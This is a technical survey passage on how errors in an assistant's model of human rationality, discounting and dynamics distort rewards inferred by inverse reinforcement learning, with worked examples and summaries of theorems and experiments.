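The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models both describe noisily rational people, but an assistant that assumes one when the person follows the other can rank the options wrongly. The models differ when a choice affects later choices. Suppose one restaurant has a single dish worth 10 and nine worth 0, while another has ten dishes worth 9 each. Ignoring discounting, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses the first restaurant 73 per cent of the time, because its best dish is worth 1 more. A maximum-entropy person with α = 1 also values the freedom to order at random, so the second restaurant is worth 9 + log 10, or 11.3, to them, and they choose it 79 per cent of the time. An assistant that assumes this person is Boltzmann-rational will infer that the second restaurant is better, although the first has the best meal according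 to the person's own reward function.

Of the errors that preserve the ordering, both models tolerate only an error in the level of noise. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that other models should behave similarly. Suppose that behaviour varied continuously with reward but did not depend on the reward's scale. Shrinking a reward towards zero would then leave behaviour unchanged, so every reward function would produce the behaviour of a person who is indifferent to everything. A useful continuous model must therefore respond to scale, at least for some rewards. Since scale does not affect the ordering, a mistake about how strongly people respond to it is a natural candidate for a harmless error.

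### A slightly wrong discount factor

Every entry in the table assumes that the assistant has the correct discount factor, γ. This is hard to ensure, because published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely and engineers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate proved that any error in γ, however small, removes the guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. The result holds for all three models, and for any other model in which shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. The only exception is an environment in which actions don't affect what happens next.

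An example from Skalse and Abate's later work on sensitivity shows the mechanism. A person can go straight to a final state or pass through another state on the way. To put numbers on it, let the person either eat at once, for a reward of 8, or cook a stew and eat one step later. Two people differ in how they feel about cooking:

| Person | Reward for cooking | Reward for eating the stew | Value of the stew plan at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.89 |
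|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 10 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Bob | −180 | 210 | 9.0 | 6.9 |

If Ann and Bob both have a discount factor of 0.9, they behave identically, so observing them cannot tell them apart. For each of them, the stew beats eating at once by exactly 1. At 0.89, the stew is still better under Ann's reward function, but eating at once is better under Bob's. Bob's rewards are Ann's plus potential shaping, where the state with the finished stew has a potential of −200. The shaping rewards for entering and leaving that state cancel at 0.9, but at 0.89 they leave a difference of 0.01 × (−200), or −2. If the error were only 0.001, a potential of −2,000 would produce the same difference.

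The general proof considers three discount factors: the one the assistant assumes, the one the person has, and the one used to compare the inferred reward with the true one. If the first two differ, the comparison factor must differ from at least one of them. If it differs from the assistant's, the assistant can't distinguish some rewards that have different optimal policies, even if the person behaves exactly as assumed. If it differs from the person's, people whose rewards have different optimal policies can behave the same way, so no human model can distinguish those rewards from behaviour.

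Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor need not lead to a similar ranking of policies, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would. Even an arbitrarily small error rules out any guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one on the STARC scale, where 0 means the same ordering of policies and 1 means the opposite ordering. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. For example, a person might gain 9 from cooking a stew and lose 10 from eating it one step later, with all other rewards zero. At γ = 0.9 the plan is worth nothing to them, so they choose at random, and they would do the same if every sign were reversed. At γ = 0.89 the first reward function favours cooking by 0.1 and the reversed one opposes it by 0.1, so two rewards that produce identical behaviour at 0.9 have opposite best policies at 0.89.

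Bob's case is unusual because he accepts 180 units of misery for a net gain of 1. If every outcome is worth between -10 and 10, a discount error of 0.01 changes the value of the stew plan by at most 0.1, which matters only for people who are nearly indifferent between the two plans. The error matters more over long delays, because a reward 50 steps away has 43 per cent less weight at γ = 0.89 than at 0.9. It can then determine whether an assistant thinks someone is saving for retirement or dislikes spending money.

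People may not discount by a constant factor. Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural evidence for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + kt. With k = 1, a person offered 8 now or 10 one step later takes the 8, because the 10 is worth only 5 to them now. When both rewards are ten steps further away, they are worth 0.73 and 0.83, and the person prefers to wait for the 10. No constant discount factor γ can reproduce this reversal. If the person's real interest is the total discounted at γ = 0.9, waiting is best in both cases, but their most frequent action is to take the 8 when it is available immediately. They therefore fail the Boltzmann model's test, and the assistant mistakes their impatience for a preference. It is an open question whether a small error in k would damage a model that assumes hyperbolic discounting as much as a small error in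 γ damages the standard models.

### Slightly wrong dynamics

The same problem arises when the assistant is wrong about what the person's actions do, or about what the person believes they do. In the earlier example, two people light a stove that works with probability 0.8. One gets 5 if it lights and the other gets 20 if it fails, so lighting it is worth 4 to both. If each could have a cold meal worth 3 instead, both would still light the stove. If the probability were 0.9, lighting it would be worth 4.5 to the first person and only 2 to the second, who should have the cold meal.

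Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the transition dynamics, even for a single action in a single state, removes the guarantee of correct optimal policies. They extended this result to the STARC distance in their work on sensitivity, with the same limit of 0.5 as for discounting.

They also describe a less contrived case, in which an agent moves around a grid whose opposite edges join up. On a slippery floor, an agent that steps right ends up to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward function gives 1 for every move with a rightward component and −1 for every move with a leftward one. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the opposite signs on the left. On the slippery floor, both average 1 for stepping right, −1 for stepping left and 0 for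 stepping up or down. On a dry floor there are no diagonal moves, so the second function rewards going left. An assistant that watches the agent only on the slippery floor cannot tell which reward function it has.

Skalse and Abate show that the result holds for every model that computes behaviour from the values Q of the available actions, however it uses them. A designer might make the human model more detailed by adding habits, fatigue or a fear of losses to the formula that turns values into choices, but a mistake about the dynamics would still affect the predicted choices through the values.

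### When two mistakes cancel

The theorems on discounting and dynamics compare the inferred reward with the true one under a single discount factor and set of dynamics. An assistant can use its inferred reward differently, and in one common case the modelling error then does no harm.

Suppose that a Boltzmann-rational person has a discount factor of 0.9, and the assistant assumes 0.91 both when it infers their reward and when it plans. It infers a reward function under which the person's most frequent action has the highest value at 0.91, and therefore chooses that action when it plans. A Boltzmann-rational person takes the best action most often, so the assistant's choice is right even though the inferred reward may be badly wrong. The same holds for errors about dynamics, such as when the person understands how a stove works and the assistant uses the designer's slightly inaccurate simulation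 of it for both inference and planning.

This makes it risky to correct the planner without also updating the inferred reward. In the stew example, an assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 may infer a reward of −182.1 for cooking and 210 for eating the stew, which gives the stew plan the value of 9 that the behaviour implies. If an engineer then corrects the discount factor to 0.9 but keeps the old inferred reward, the value of the stew plan falls to 6.9 and the assistant serves the quick meal, which is the worse choice.

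The mistakes do not cancel if the person is the one who misunderstands the dynamics. Suppose the stove works only half the time, but the person believes it works 80 per cent of the time. If a lit stove is worth 5 to them, trying to light it is really worth 2.5, which is less than the cold meal. They think it is worth 4, so they usually try, and their most frequent action is no longer the best one. An assistant that assumes their beliefs are accurate will infer that they like hot food more than they do, and will keep trying to light the stove for them.

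The mistakes also don't cancel if the assistant acts under different conditions from the person, as most assistants do. Suppose a robot's lighter works 90 per cent of the time and the person's worked 80 per cent of the time. Even if the robot has a perfect human model and knows the person's success rate, it cannot tell whether it is helping someone who wants the stove lit or someone who hopes that the gas is off, and at 90 per cent those two people need different things. Skalse and Abate proved that, for all the standard models, behaviour under one set of dynamics or one discount factor cannot guarantee the right optimal policies under another; only a change in the starting state is always safe.

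### Ruling out strange rewards

Most of these failures depend on people like Bob, or like the person who hopes the gas is off. A single counterexample breaks a guarantee over all reward functions, so an assistant that can rule out strange rewards in advance may do much better than the theorems suggest. Skalse and Abate show that narrowing the set of possible rewards never destroys a model's existing robustness and can remove the counterexamples behind the negative results.

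They give the example of a person who cares about only one transition, such as taking a cake out of the oven. Shaping spreads reward over several transitions, so it cannot turn one such reward function into another. If every action has a certain outcome, the quickest route to the cake is best at any discount factor, so an error in γ does not change the best policy. When outcomes are uncertain, the discount factor can matter even for this narrow set of rewards. Suppose a quick recipe produces a cake in one step but fails permanently half the time, while a slow one always succeeds in five. At γ = 0.8 the quick recipe has the higher value (0.50 against 0.41), but at γ = 0.9 the slow one does (0.66 against 0.50).

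Requiring rewards to depend only on the state and the action, and not on the outcome, is a milder restriction that may achieve less than it seems to. It rules out the example of the person who hopes that the gas is off, because redistribution alone can no longer change the reward. But redistribution can still combine with shaping, which makes the shaping term for an action an average over the states that might follow it. This average depends on the dynamics, so an error in the dynamics can still give different best policies to two rewards that produced the same behaviour.

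The designer can also treat the restriction as probabilistic. Suppose that 95 per cent of people have simple reward functions, under some precise definition of "simple", and that the assistant always chooses a simple reward when one fits. If its human model is robust on the set of simple rewards, it will infer a reward equivalent to the true one for at least 95 per cent of people. There is no guarantee for the rest, because a person whose true reward is outside the set may behave just like someone whose reward is inside it. The assistant will then infer the simple reward, however long it watches.

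## Whether a small error in the human model stays small

The results on equivalence show only whether an error preserves the ranking of policies. A designer whose human model is slightly wrong also needs to know whether the inferred reward will be only slightly wrong. Two groups appear to disagree about this. Hong and colleagues conclude that reward learning improves as human models improve, while Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

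### A tiny bias that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues first show that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Their assistant uses maximum likelihood, choosing the reward parameters θ that make the observed actions most probable under its human model. For any human model and any set of observed actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every goal, but for whom the assistant infers the wrong parameters. The distance between the inferred and true parameters is at least half the largest distance between any two candidates.

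The construction adds a narrow spike of probability at each action the assistant observed, and only for people with one particular goal. In the paper's example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ), which is highest at a = θ. The assistant assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational. This is nearly right, but people with θ below 0.001 greatly overvalue a tiny window of actions, so they are a billion times as likely to choose one of those actions as the model predicts. If the window is close to 1 and the assistant observes one action from it, the assistant infers that θ is close to 1, although the spike exists only for people whose θ is close to 0.

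If the window is 10⁻¹² wide, the KL divergence between the real and assumed behaviour is about 0.01, and a narrower window makes it smaller. But this person picks a number inside the window only about once in 1,700 tries. The observation counts as likely in the theorem because the probability density is highest there, yet nearly all the person's other choices would be evidence for the correct θ. Hong and colleagues consider such a case improbable in practice, because the bias has to affect the actions in the assistant's data without affecting neighbouring actions.

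### When the damage has a limit

Their positive result requires *strong log-concavity*. To check for this property, fix one action and plot the logarithm of its probability against the reward parameter. The curve has to bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Each action then has a single best explanation, and other explanations fit worse the further they are from it. Under this condition, Hong and colleagues prove that

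E[ ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ] ≤ (2/c) D

where D is the KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour for the person's true goal, averaged over the states the person visits. Because the left side is a squared distance, making D a hundred times smaller makes the largest possible distance ten times smaller.

With unlimited data, a shorter argument than the paper's gives the same bound. With the true parameters, the assumed model falls short of perfect prediction by D. The inferred parameters fit best, but they can't do better than perfect prediction, so they predict better than the true ones by at most D. If the true parameters are a distance d from the inferred ones, strong log-concavity means they predict worse by at least (c/2)d², so (c/2)d² is at most D. The paper assumes that both the real and the assumed behaviour are log-concave, but this argument requires the property only for the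 assumed model, which the designer can inspect.

In the choice between tea and coffee, let θ be how much more the person values tea, and let β be 1. If p is the probability of choosing tea, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is largest when the person is indifferent and shrinks as they become more decisive. The value of c is the smallest curvature over all the preferences the assistant considers possible.

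| Strongest preference considered | c | Largest error in the inferred preference when D = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 1.7 |

Someone who values tea 5 units more than coffee picks coffee less than once in a hundred times, so it is hard to tell from their choices whether the true difference is 4 or 6. If the assistant sets no upper limit on how strong preferences can be, c is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

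Log-concavity can fail in longer tasks, where an action is worth as much as the best plan that starts with it. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid in which moving up from the centre is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. If the alternative is worth 6, moving up is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6. A person with β = 1 then moves up 98 per cent of the time at θ = 0, 27 per cent at θ = 5, and 98 per cent at θ = 10. An assistant that sees the person move up almost every time can explain this equally well by a θ near 0 or near 10, and a slight error in the human model can decide which one it picks.

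The paper also bounds D for two systematic biases. If the person misunderstands what their actions do, D is at most proportional to the error in their beliefs about the transition probabilities. If they are too impatient, D is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. But the constants are very large. With five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in the paper's gridworlds, the bound on D is 75,000 times the error in the transition probabilities. An error of 0.01 would allow a KL divergence of 750, so evidence that ordinary biases do limited damage has to come from experiments.

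### What happened in the experiments

The first experiments by Hong and colleagues used three small gridworlds containing walls, lava, a distant goal and a nearer waypoint. The waypoint was worth 1 and the goal was worth θ, which the assistant had to infer. The true value of θ was 3. Every move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this chance and headed for the goal along dangerous routes. Others were too impatient and settled for the waypoint. The assistant assumed that all of them were noisily rational, with correct beliefs and the correct discount factor.

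As either bias grew, both the KL divergence and the error in the inferred reward grew, and small divergences always came with small reward errors. The same degree of overconfidence distorted the inferred reward more in one gridworld than in the other two, but it also changed behaviour more there. The divergence therefore predicted reward error better than the size of the person's false belief did.

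The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The assistant had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 observed actions. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways, and others had stopped training too early. Reward error again rose with divergence, without sudden jumps.

Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players' combined play and treated it as the real human behaviour. They started with a human model that assumed near-optimal play and mixed in a growing share of that policy. The inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate as the share increased. In a second test, they kept the assumption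 of near-optimal play and moved the demonstrator's behaviour from optimal towards human. The error in the inferred reward again grew with the gap between the model and the behaviour.

These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Mixing in the correct policy shrinks every part of the error at once, and the KL divergence must fall along such a path. Designers who improve a human model, however, usually correct one bias and leave others in place. Each task also had only one unknown number, which left few wrong rewards for the assistant to infer. The experiments measured error in the inferred reward but did not measure the loss from acting on it.

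### Small changes in behaviour, opposite rankings

Skalse and Abate object to measuring that error by the plain distance between reward functions, which is a poor guide to how they rank policies. They use the STARC distance instead. To calculate it, take every reward function that differs from R only by potential shaping or redistribution, and choose the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Call this c(R). Dividing c(R) by its length gives a standardised reward, s(R), and the distance is

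d(R1, R2) = ½ ‖s(R1) − s(R2)‖

If c(R) is zero, the person is indifferent to everything and s(R) is zero too.

When the person makes a single choice between dishes, standardising means subtracting the average reward and rescaling. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for soup, salad and toast become 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Rewards of 200, 100 and 0 become the same numbers, so the distance between the two sets of rewards is zero. Swapping the rewards for salad and toast gives a distance of 0.5, and reversing the whole order gives 1. An indifferent person is 0.5 away from everyone who has a preference. Skalse and Abate describe two rewards at right angles as about 0.5 apart, but the formula gives 0.71.

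Their central condition is *separation*. A human model is separating, for a given ε and δ, if any two rewards more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart. They proved that a model keeps the reward error within ε for every behavioural error up to δ if and only if it has this property. To see why separation is necessary, suppose the model predicts nearly the same behaviour for two people with very different rewards, and each person in fact behaves as the model predicts for the other. The model is almost right about both people's behaviour, but the assistant infers the wrong reward for each.

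No continuous human model is separating for any ε below 1, however small δ is. For example, suppose one person prefers soup to salad by 0.01 and another prefers salad to soup by 0.01. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that the first chooses soup 50.25 per cent of the time and the second 49.75 per cent. The KL divergence between these predictions is only 0.00005, but the two rewards are as far apart as the STARC distance allows.

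Skalse and Abate show that setting a minimum Euclidean length to exclude tiny rewards, which few people are likely to have, doesn't solve the problem. Adding the same large shaping term to both rewards can make them longer than any chosen minimum without changing the person's behaviour or preferences.

Skalse and Abate have two further objections to the positive result of Hong and colleagues. First, it assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice because shaping and redistribution change the reward without changing behaviour. Second, they call strong log-concavity an opaque condition and say the paper doesn't establish whether it normally holds. Hong and colleagues had acknowledged most of this. They described the uniqueness assumption as rather strong, treated ambiguity about rewards as a separate problem, and suggested that future work use better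 measures of distance. The measure they cited, EPIC, would not have satisfied Skalse and Abate, because it can assign nearly the maximum distance to two rewards that differ only by redistribution.

The objection about uniqueness explains why the two groups' results on discounting do not contradict each other. Strong log-concavity requires behaviour to change whenever the reward parameters do, so it excludes any family of rewards in which two members differ only by shaping, as Ann's and Bob's did in the stew example. A small error about impatience causes a limited error in the inferred reward if the assistant considers only people like Ann, but there is no such limit if it also considers people like Bob.

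### How much a reversed ranking loses

Neither group calculates what an assistant loses by acting on a reversed ranking when the person was almost indifferent, but the definitions are enough to derive it. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options and prefers one of them by x. An assistant that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person infers the wrong preference only if the person chooses the better option less than half the time. The KL divergence between such behaviour and the model's prediction is at least

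D = log cosh(βx / 2)

Strong preferences are therefore hard to reverse. The table gives the strongest preference that an error of each size can reverse when β = 1. This is also the most the assistant can lose each time it chooses for the person.

| KL divergence | Strongest preference it can reverse |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 3.3 |

As the error shrinks, so does the largest possible loss, even though the STARC distance can stay at its maximum of 1. The two are consistent because the STARC distance limits the loss only as a fraction of what is at stake. Skalse and Abate state this guarantee as

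loss ≤ U × (value of the best policy − value of the worst policy) × d

where U is a constant. For someone who is almost indifferent, the difference between the best and worst policies is tiny, so even a complete reversal loses little.

The preference that a given error can reverse and the loss that can result both grow with the size of the task. A KL divergence of 0.0001 can reverse a preference of about 0.03 when there are two about equally likely options, and about 0.15 when there are fifty. Losses also add up over the steps of a task. With a discount factor of 0.98, the total can reach fifty times the largest loss at a single step. Both still shrink to zero with the error, as long as the assistant acts in the environment where it watched the person. The assistant loses even less if it chooses from a continuous range of actions. Loss near an optimum is quadratic in the reward error, so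 the limit on squared reward error makes the loss roughly proportional to D.

The same reasoning suggests a way around the negative theorem. The designer can set a minimum and a maximum length for c(R), the reward left after removing shaping and redistribution, instead of a minimum length for R. In a finite environment, the Boltzmann model is then separating, meaning that for every ε some positive δ works. Within those limits, any two rewards more than ε apart produce different policies, and the difference between the policies cannot get arbitrarily close to zero. The minimum excludes people who hardly care about anything in that environment. The maximum is necessary because people with very strong preferences almost never make mistakes. Someone who values soup at 100, salad at 50 and toast at 0 will nearly always make soup. So will someone who likes soup just as much but prefers toast to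 salad, so the two are hard to tell apart.

According to Skalse and Abate, an error in the human model keeps the inferred reward within a given STARC distance of the true reward only if the person behaves as the model predicts for some slightly altered version of the true reward. Apart from changes that preserve the ranking, the permitted alteration is proportional to the length of c(R), so the model has to be more accurate when the person has less at stake.

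### When the reward is used somewhere else

An assistant may learn a reward where little is at stake and then act on it where much more is. Suppose a person dislikes climbing stairs by 0.02 per metre and has to choose between two routes. The left route climbs 1 metre more, but the person has a habit of turning left, which adds 0.05 to that route's appeal. With β = 1, they go left 50.75 per cent of the time. An assistant that knew their true dislike of stairs but not their habit would predict 49.5 per cent, so the KL divergence between their actual choices and the prediction is only about 0.0003. But if the assistant has to infer the reward from their behaviour, it concludes that they enjoy stairs by 0.03 per metre.

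On the original routes, the person loses 0.02 per trip when the assistant acts on this mistake. In a tower where one route climbs 100 metres more than the other, the assistant chooses the longer climb and the person loses 2 per trip. The human model is no worse than before, but the loss is a hundred times larger because the outcome depends more on the weight that the assistant got wrong.

The assistant would have done better to learn from choices with more at stake. If the original routes had differed by 10 metres, the same habit would have led it to infer that the person dislikes stairs by 0.015 per metre. That estimate is still inaccurate, but it is good enough for the assistant to choose correctly in the tower. Making the difference between the routes ten times larger makes c in the bound on reward error about a hundred times larger.

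Reusing a learned reward in a new environment can also cause losses when the human model is correct, as with the robot whose lighter was more reliable than the person's. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated people who behaved exactly as the assistant assumed. After 100 demonstrations in a single environment, the learned reward led to a worst-case loss of 0.18 across 1,000 new environments. Spreading 100 demonstrations over ten environments with very different dynamics reduced the worst-case loss to 0.03. Their theory includes a term for the parts of the reward that none of the observed environments reveal, and more demonstrations in those environments do not reduce that term.

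### Two bounds from 2026

Villin and colleagues also work out what happens when the assistant assumes the wrong amount of noise. Their simulated people follow the maximum causal entropy model. Let η_real be the person's actual reliability, and η_assumed the assistant's assumption. The person then behaves as the assistant would expect if their rewards were multiplied by η_real/η_assumed. The additional loss is at most proportional to

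(η_real / η_assumed − 1)²

so halving the error reduces this limit to a quarter. For example, suppose a person values tea 1 more than coffee and the correct η is 1. If the assistant's inferred preference is 10 per cent too strong, it loses about 0.0010, and if the preference is 20 per cent too strong, it loses about 0.0037. More demonstrations do not remove this loss.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that a wrong noise level preserves the ranking of policies. Villin and colleagues include randomness in the assistant's objective, so an assistant with the wrong scale loses value by acting too randomly or too predictably. An assistant that takes the best action would avoid this loss.

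The theorem applies only to small mismatches, and the permitted size is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps. If η is 1, the task has ten steps, and the features and the reward parameters are vectors of length 1, the noise level has to be correct to within about 1 per cent. The result is therefore reassuring when the noise level is already nearly right, but it doesn't cover a designer who is unsure whether β is 1 or 3.

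A different error arises when the assistant misjudges the situation the person was responding to. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies an assistant that learns from comparisons between pairs of action sequences. The assistant cannot observe part of the situation, such as what a user intends or how they have interpreted a message. It uses a learned model to estimate this hidden state at each step, then infers the reward as if its estimates were correct.

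One part of their bound on the error in the reward parameters shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Another part is proportional to the square root of ε, the average error in the assistant's beliefs about the hidden state, so making those beliefs a hundred times more accurate reduces that part only tenfold. The two parts reach a similar size after a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε. Beyond that point, more comparisons lower the bound very little unless the assistant's beliefs also improve.

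Belief errors can also build up from one step to the next. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay limited if the hidden state changes randomly enough for old mistakes to lose their influence. A user's shifting attention might satisfy this condition, but the fixed hidden goal that assistance games usually assume does not. The bound also multiplies both the sampling error and the direct effect of belief errors by about 500 million for sequences of ten steps with features and reward weights of size 1. A designer can therefore use the square-root rate to judge how the worst case improves as beliefs become more accurate, but not to determine how accurate they need to be.

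## Which kinds of human error do the most damage in experiments

The theorems have to hold for every reward function and every possible bias, so designers can rarely use them to work out how accurate a human model needs to be. Experiments can show how a particular error affects a particular assistant. The main ones test four assumptions: how reliably people choose, how far ahead they plan, which options they consider, and whether they are trying to teach the assistant. Researchers mostly simulate the people, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check what the assistant inferred. Some of the experiments measure regret, but others measure only the assistant's beliefs.

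### Misjudging how reliable people are

A wrong β preserves the ranking of policies if the assistant has unlimited data and infers the whole reward function from one kind of behaviour. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without those conditions in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Simulated people moved around gridworlds where each cell's colour determined its reward. The assistant received only five pieces of feedback, either demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, or decisions about when to stop a moving robot. One version of the assistant always assumed a β of 1, while another first estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback that people gave while pursuing known rewards.

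When people were much less reliable than the default assumed, the default assistant had clearly higher regret, so the error changed its actions. The assistant that estimated β did about as well as one given the true value. Setting β too low did much less harm than setting it too high.

This asymmetry comes from how an assistant interprets mistakes. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options, and its reward is 1 lower. Under their true reward function, the probability of this mistake is 0.27 at β = 1 but only 0.007 at β = 5. An assistant that assumes β = 5 will therefore conclude that the person almost certainly wanted the worse option, while one that assumes too low a β merely learns slowly. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that if the person never makes mistakes, their true reward function fits their choices best at any β, but a stronger preference for the same option would fit even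 better. With only two options, the assistant would still choose correctly.

A 2026 experiment in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found a similar asymmetry. The researchers trained an assistant on every combination of true and assumed β, using four values that ranged from random to optimal behaviour, and gave it 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With little data, the assistant did best when it assumed people were less reliable than they were. Overall, slightly underestimating people's reliability was safer than overestimating it. The researchers measured how much probability the learned policy gave to the best action. A policy can give that action too little probability and still choose it most often, so the result doesn't show how many decisions changed.

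#### Combining different kinds of feedback

Even with plenty of data, β matters when an assistant combines feedback of different quality. Suppose a person presses the coffee button twice on an awkward drinks machine, then says "tea" when the assistant asks. Their β is 0.5 for the buttons and 2 for the answer, and the drink they want is worth 1 more than the other. The log likelihood ratio in favour of tea is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5, or 1, so with even priors the assistant should be 73 per cent sure that they want tea. If it assumes a β of 1 for both, the ratio is 1 − 1 − 1, or −1, and it serves coffee. The choice depends on the ratio between the two values of β, so doubling both correct values would still lead the assistant to serve tea.

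The assistant must also be able to compensate for a wrong β by inferring larger or smaller rewards. For this, Villin and colleagues require the rescaled reward to stay within the size limit that the assistant sets in advance.

#### Choosing what to ask

The value of β also determines which kind of feedback the assistant should request. Suppose a person wants one of eight dishes, and each is equally likely to be the one they want. That dish is worth 1 to them, and the others are worth 0. The assistant can watch them cook one dish or ask which of two menus they prefer, each listing four of the dishes. The table gives the expected information in bits. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities.

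| True β | Watching the person cook | Asking about the menus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 0.72 |

Watching a reliable cook tells the assistant more than asking any question with two possible answers. Watching an unreliable cook can tell it less, because the person has seven wrong dishes to choose from when cooking but only one wrong menu when answering. If the true β is 0.5 and the assistant assumes 3, it overestimates the cook's reliability and chooses to watch. It then becomes 74 per cent sure that the person wants the dish they cooked, when it should be 19 per cent sure.

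Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in their gridworlds. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback when people were highly reliable, and comparisons were better when people were less reliable. In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot, while the default assistant assumed 1 for all three. Correcting β was especially important for choosing questions, because the default assistant underrated the comparisons. In another test, the default β was too high for every kind of feedback, and correcting it mattered more for interpreting the answers. The advice to assume a low β is therefore safer for interpreting feedback than for deciding which feedback to request.

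They also tested seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and answered easy comparison questions. Estimating β improved what the assistant learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons. The benefit was particularly large when the assistant chose between the two kinds of feedback. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would usually be, and the method requires people to pursue a reward that the experimenter assigns. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* extends the idea by setting a separate β for each comparison, so that answers likely to be unreliable carry less weight.

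### Misjudging how people plan

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied systematic biases by altering the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over a of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Each bias changes one part of the equation. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives a Boltzmann-rational person. Shifting the probabilities P towards good outcomes gives an optimist, and distorting the rewards r gives someone who fears losses. Lowering γ, or applying the equation only a few times, gives someone short-sighted.

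#### When a bias helps

The researchers first gave the assistant the correct model of each simulated person. In random environments with ten states and 64 possible reward functions, the assistant learned more from seven of the eight departures from rationality, when set to the right strength, than from perfectly rational behaviour. The exception was the distorted view of gains and losses.

A bias can help an assistant infer a person's rewards because rational people with different rewards often act alike. In one gridworld, a rational person always walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 1 or 0. Someone who looks only five steps ahead takes the nearer reward only if it is worth 1. An assistant that knows how far this person looks ahead can therefore tell the two cases apart.

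The same thing happened in a driving simulation where the assistant had to work out which of four weights a driver placed on keeping to a target speed. It learned almost nothing from a driver who planned seven steps ahead, but it learned about as much from one who planned three steps ahead as if it had narrowed the four possibilities to two.

Chan and colleagues then used a different inference method and measured how well a car would drive with the inferred reward. They scored the inferred reward by its similarity to the true one, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. They scored the driving from 0 for holding a constant speed to 1 for the best possible path.

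| Steps the driver planned ahead | Similarity of inferred reward to true reward | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The very poor estimate in the last row still gave fairly good driving, and the best estimate did not give the best driving.

#### A short-sighted walker

The results were much worse when the assistant wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise with a β of 10. In the random environments, this mistake damaged the inferred reward far more than changing from one bias to another did. Sometimes the assistant would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial beliefs.

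Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a walker on a frozen lake who can head for a reward at the top or one at the bottom. Suppose, to simplify, that the bottom reward is three steps away and the top one six, with no slipping and a discount factor of 0.99. Each reward is worth a whole number from 0 to 4, which gives 25 equally likely combinations. In this case, the top reward is worth 4 and the bottom one 1. After discounting, going up is worth 3.80 and going down 0.98. But the walker looks only four steps ahead, so they see only the bottom reward and go down. If they saw no reward, they would stay where they were.

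An assistant that assumes a β of 10 and unlimited foresight calculates that someone with these rewards would go down less than once in a trillion tries. It becomes 76 per cent sure that the bottom reward is larger and 24 per cent sure that the two are equal. Suppose the assistant must fetch one of the rewards for the walker and can first ask which they prefer, at a loss of 0.2. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the assistant gives to the true combination, so lower is better.

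| Assistant's assumption | Log loss | Action | Value to the walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks four steps ahead (correct) | 3.0 | ask | 3.60 |
| None: keeps its initial beliefs | 3.2 | ask | 3.60 |
| Boltzmann, β = 10 | 30.8 | fetch the bottom reward | 0.98 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.1 | 3.4 | ask | 3.60 |

If the assistant could not ask, it would fetch the bottom reward under all four assumptions, because that reward is nearer and nothing suggests the top one is larger. The wrong model does harm here by making the assistant too confident to ask. When Chan and colleagues tested wrong models, they measured only beliefs, so their results do not show how often such errors change an action.

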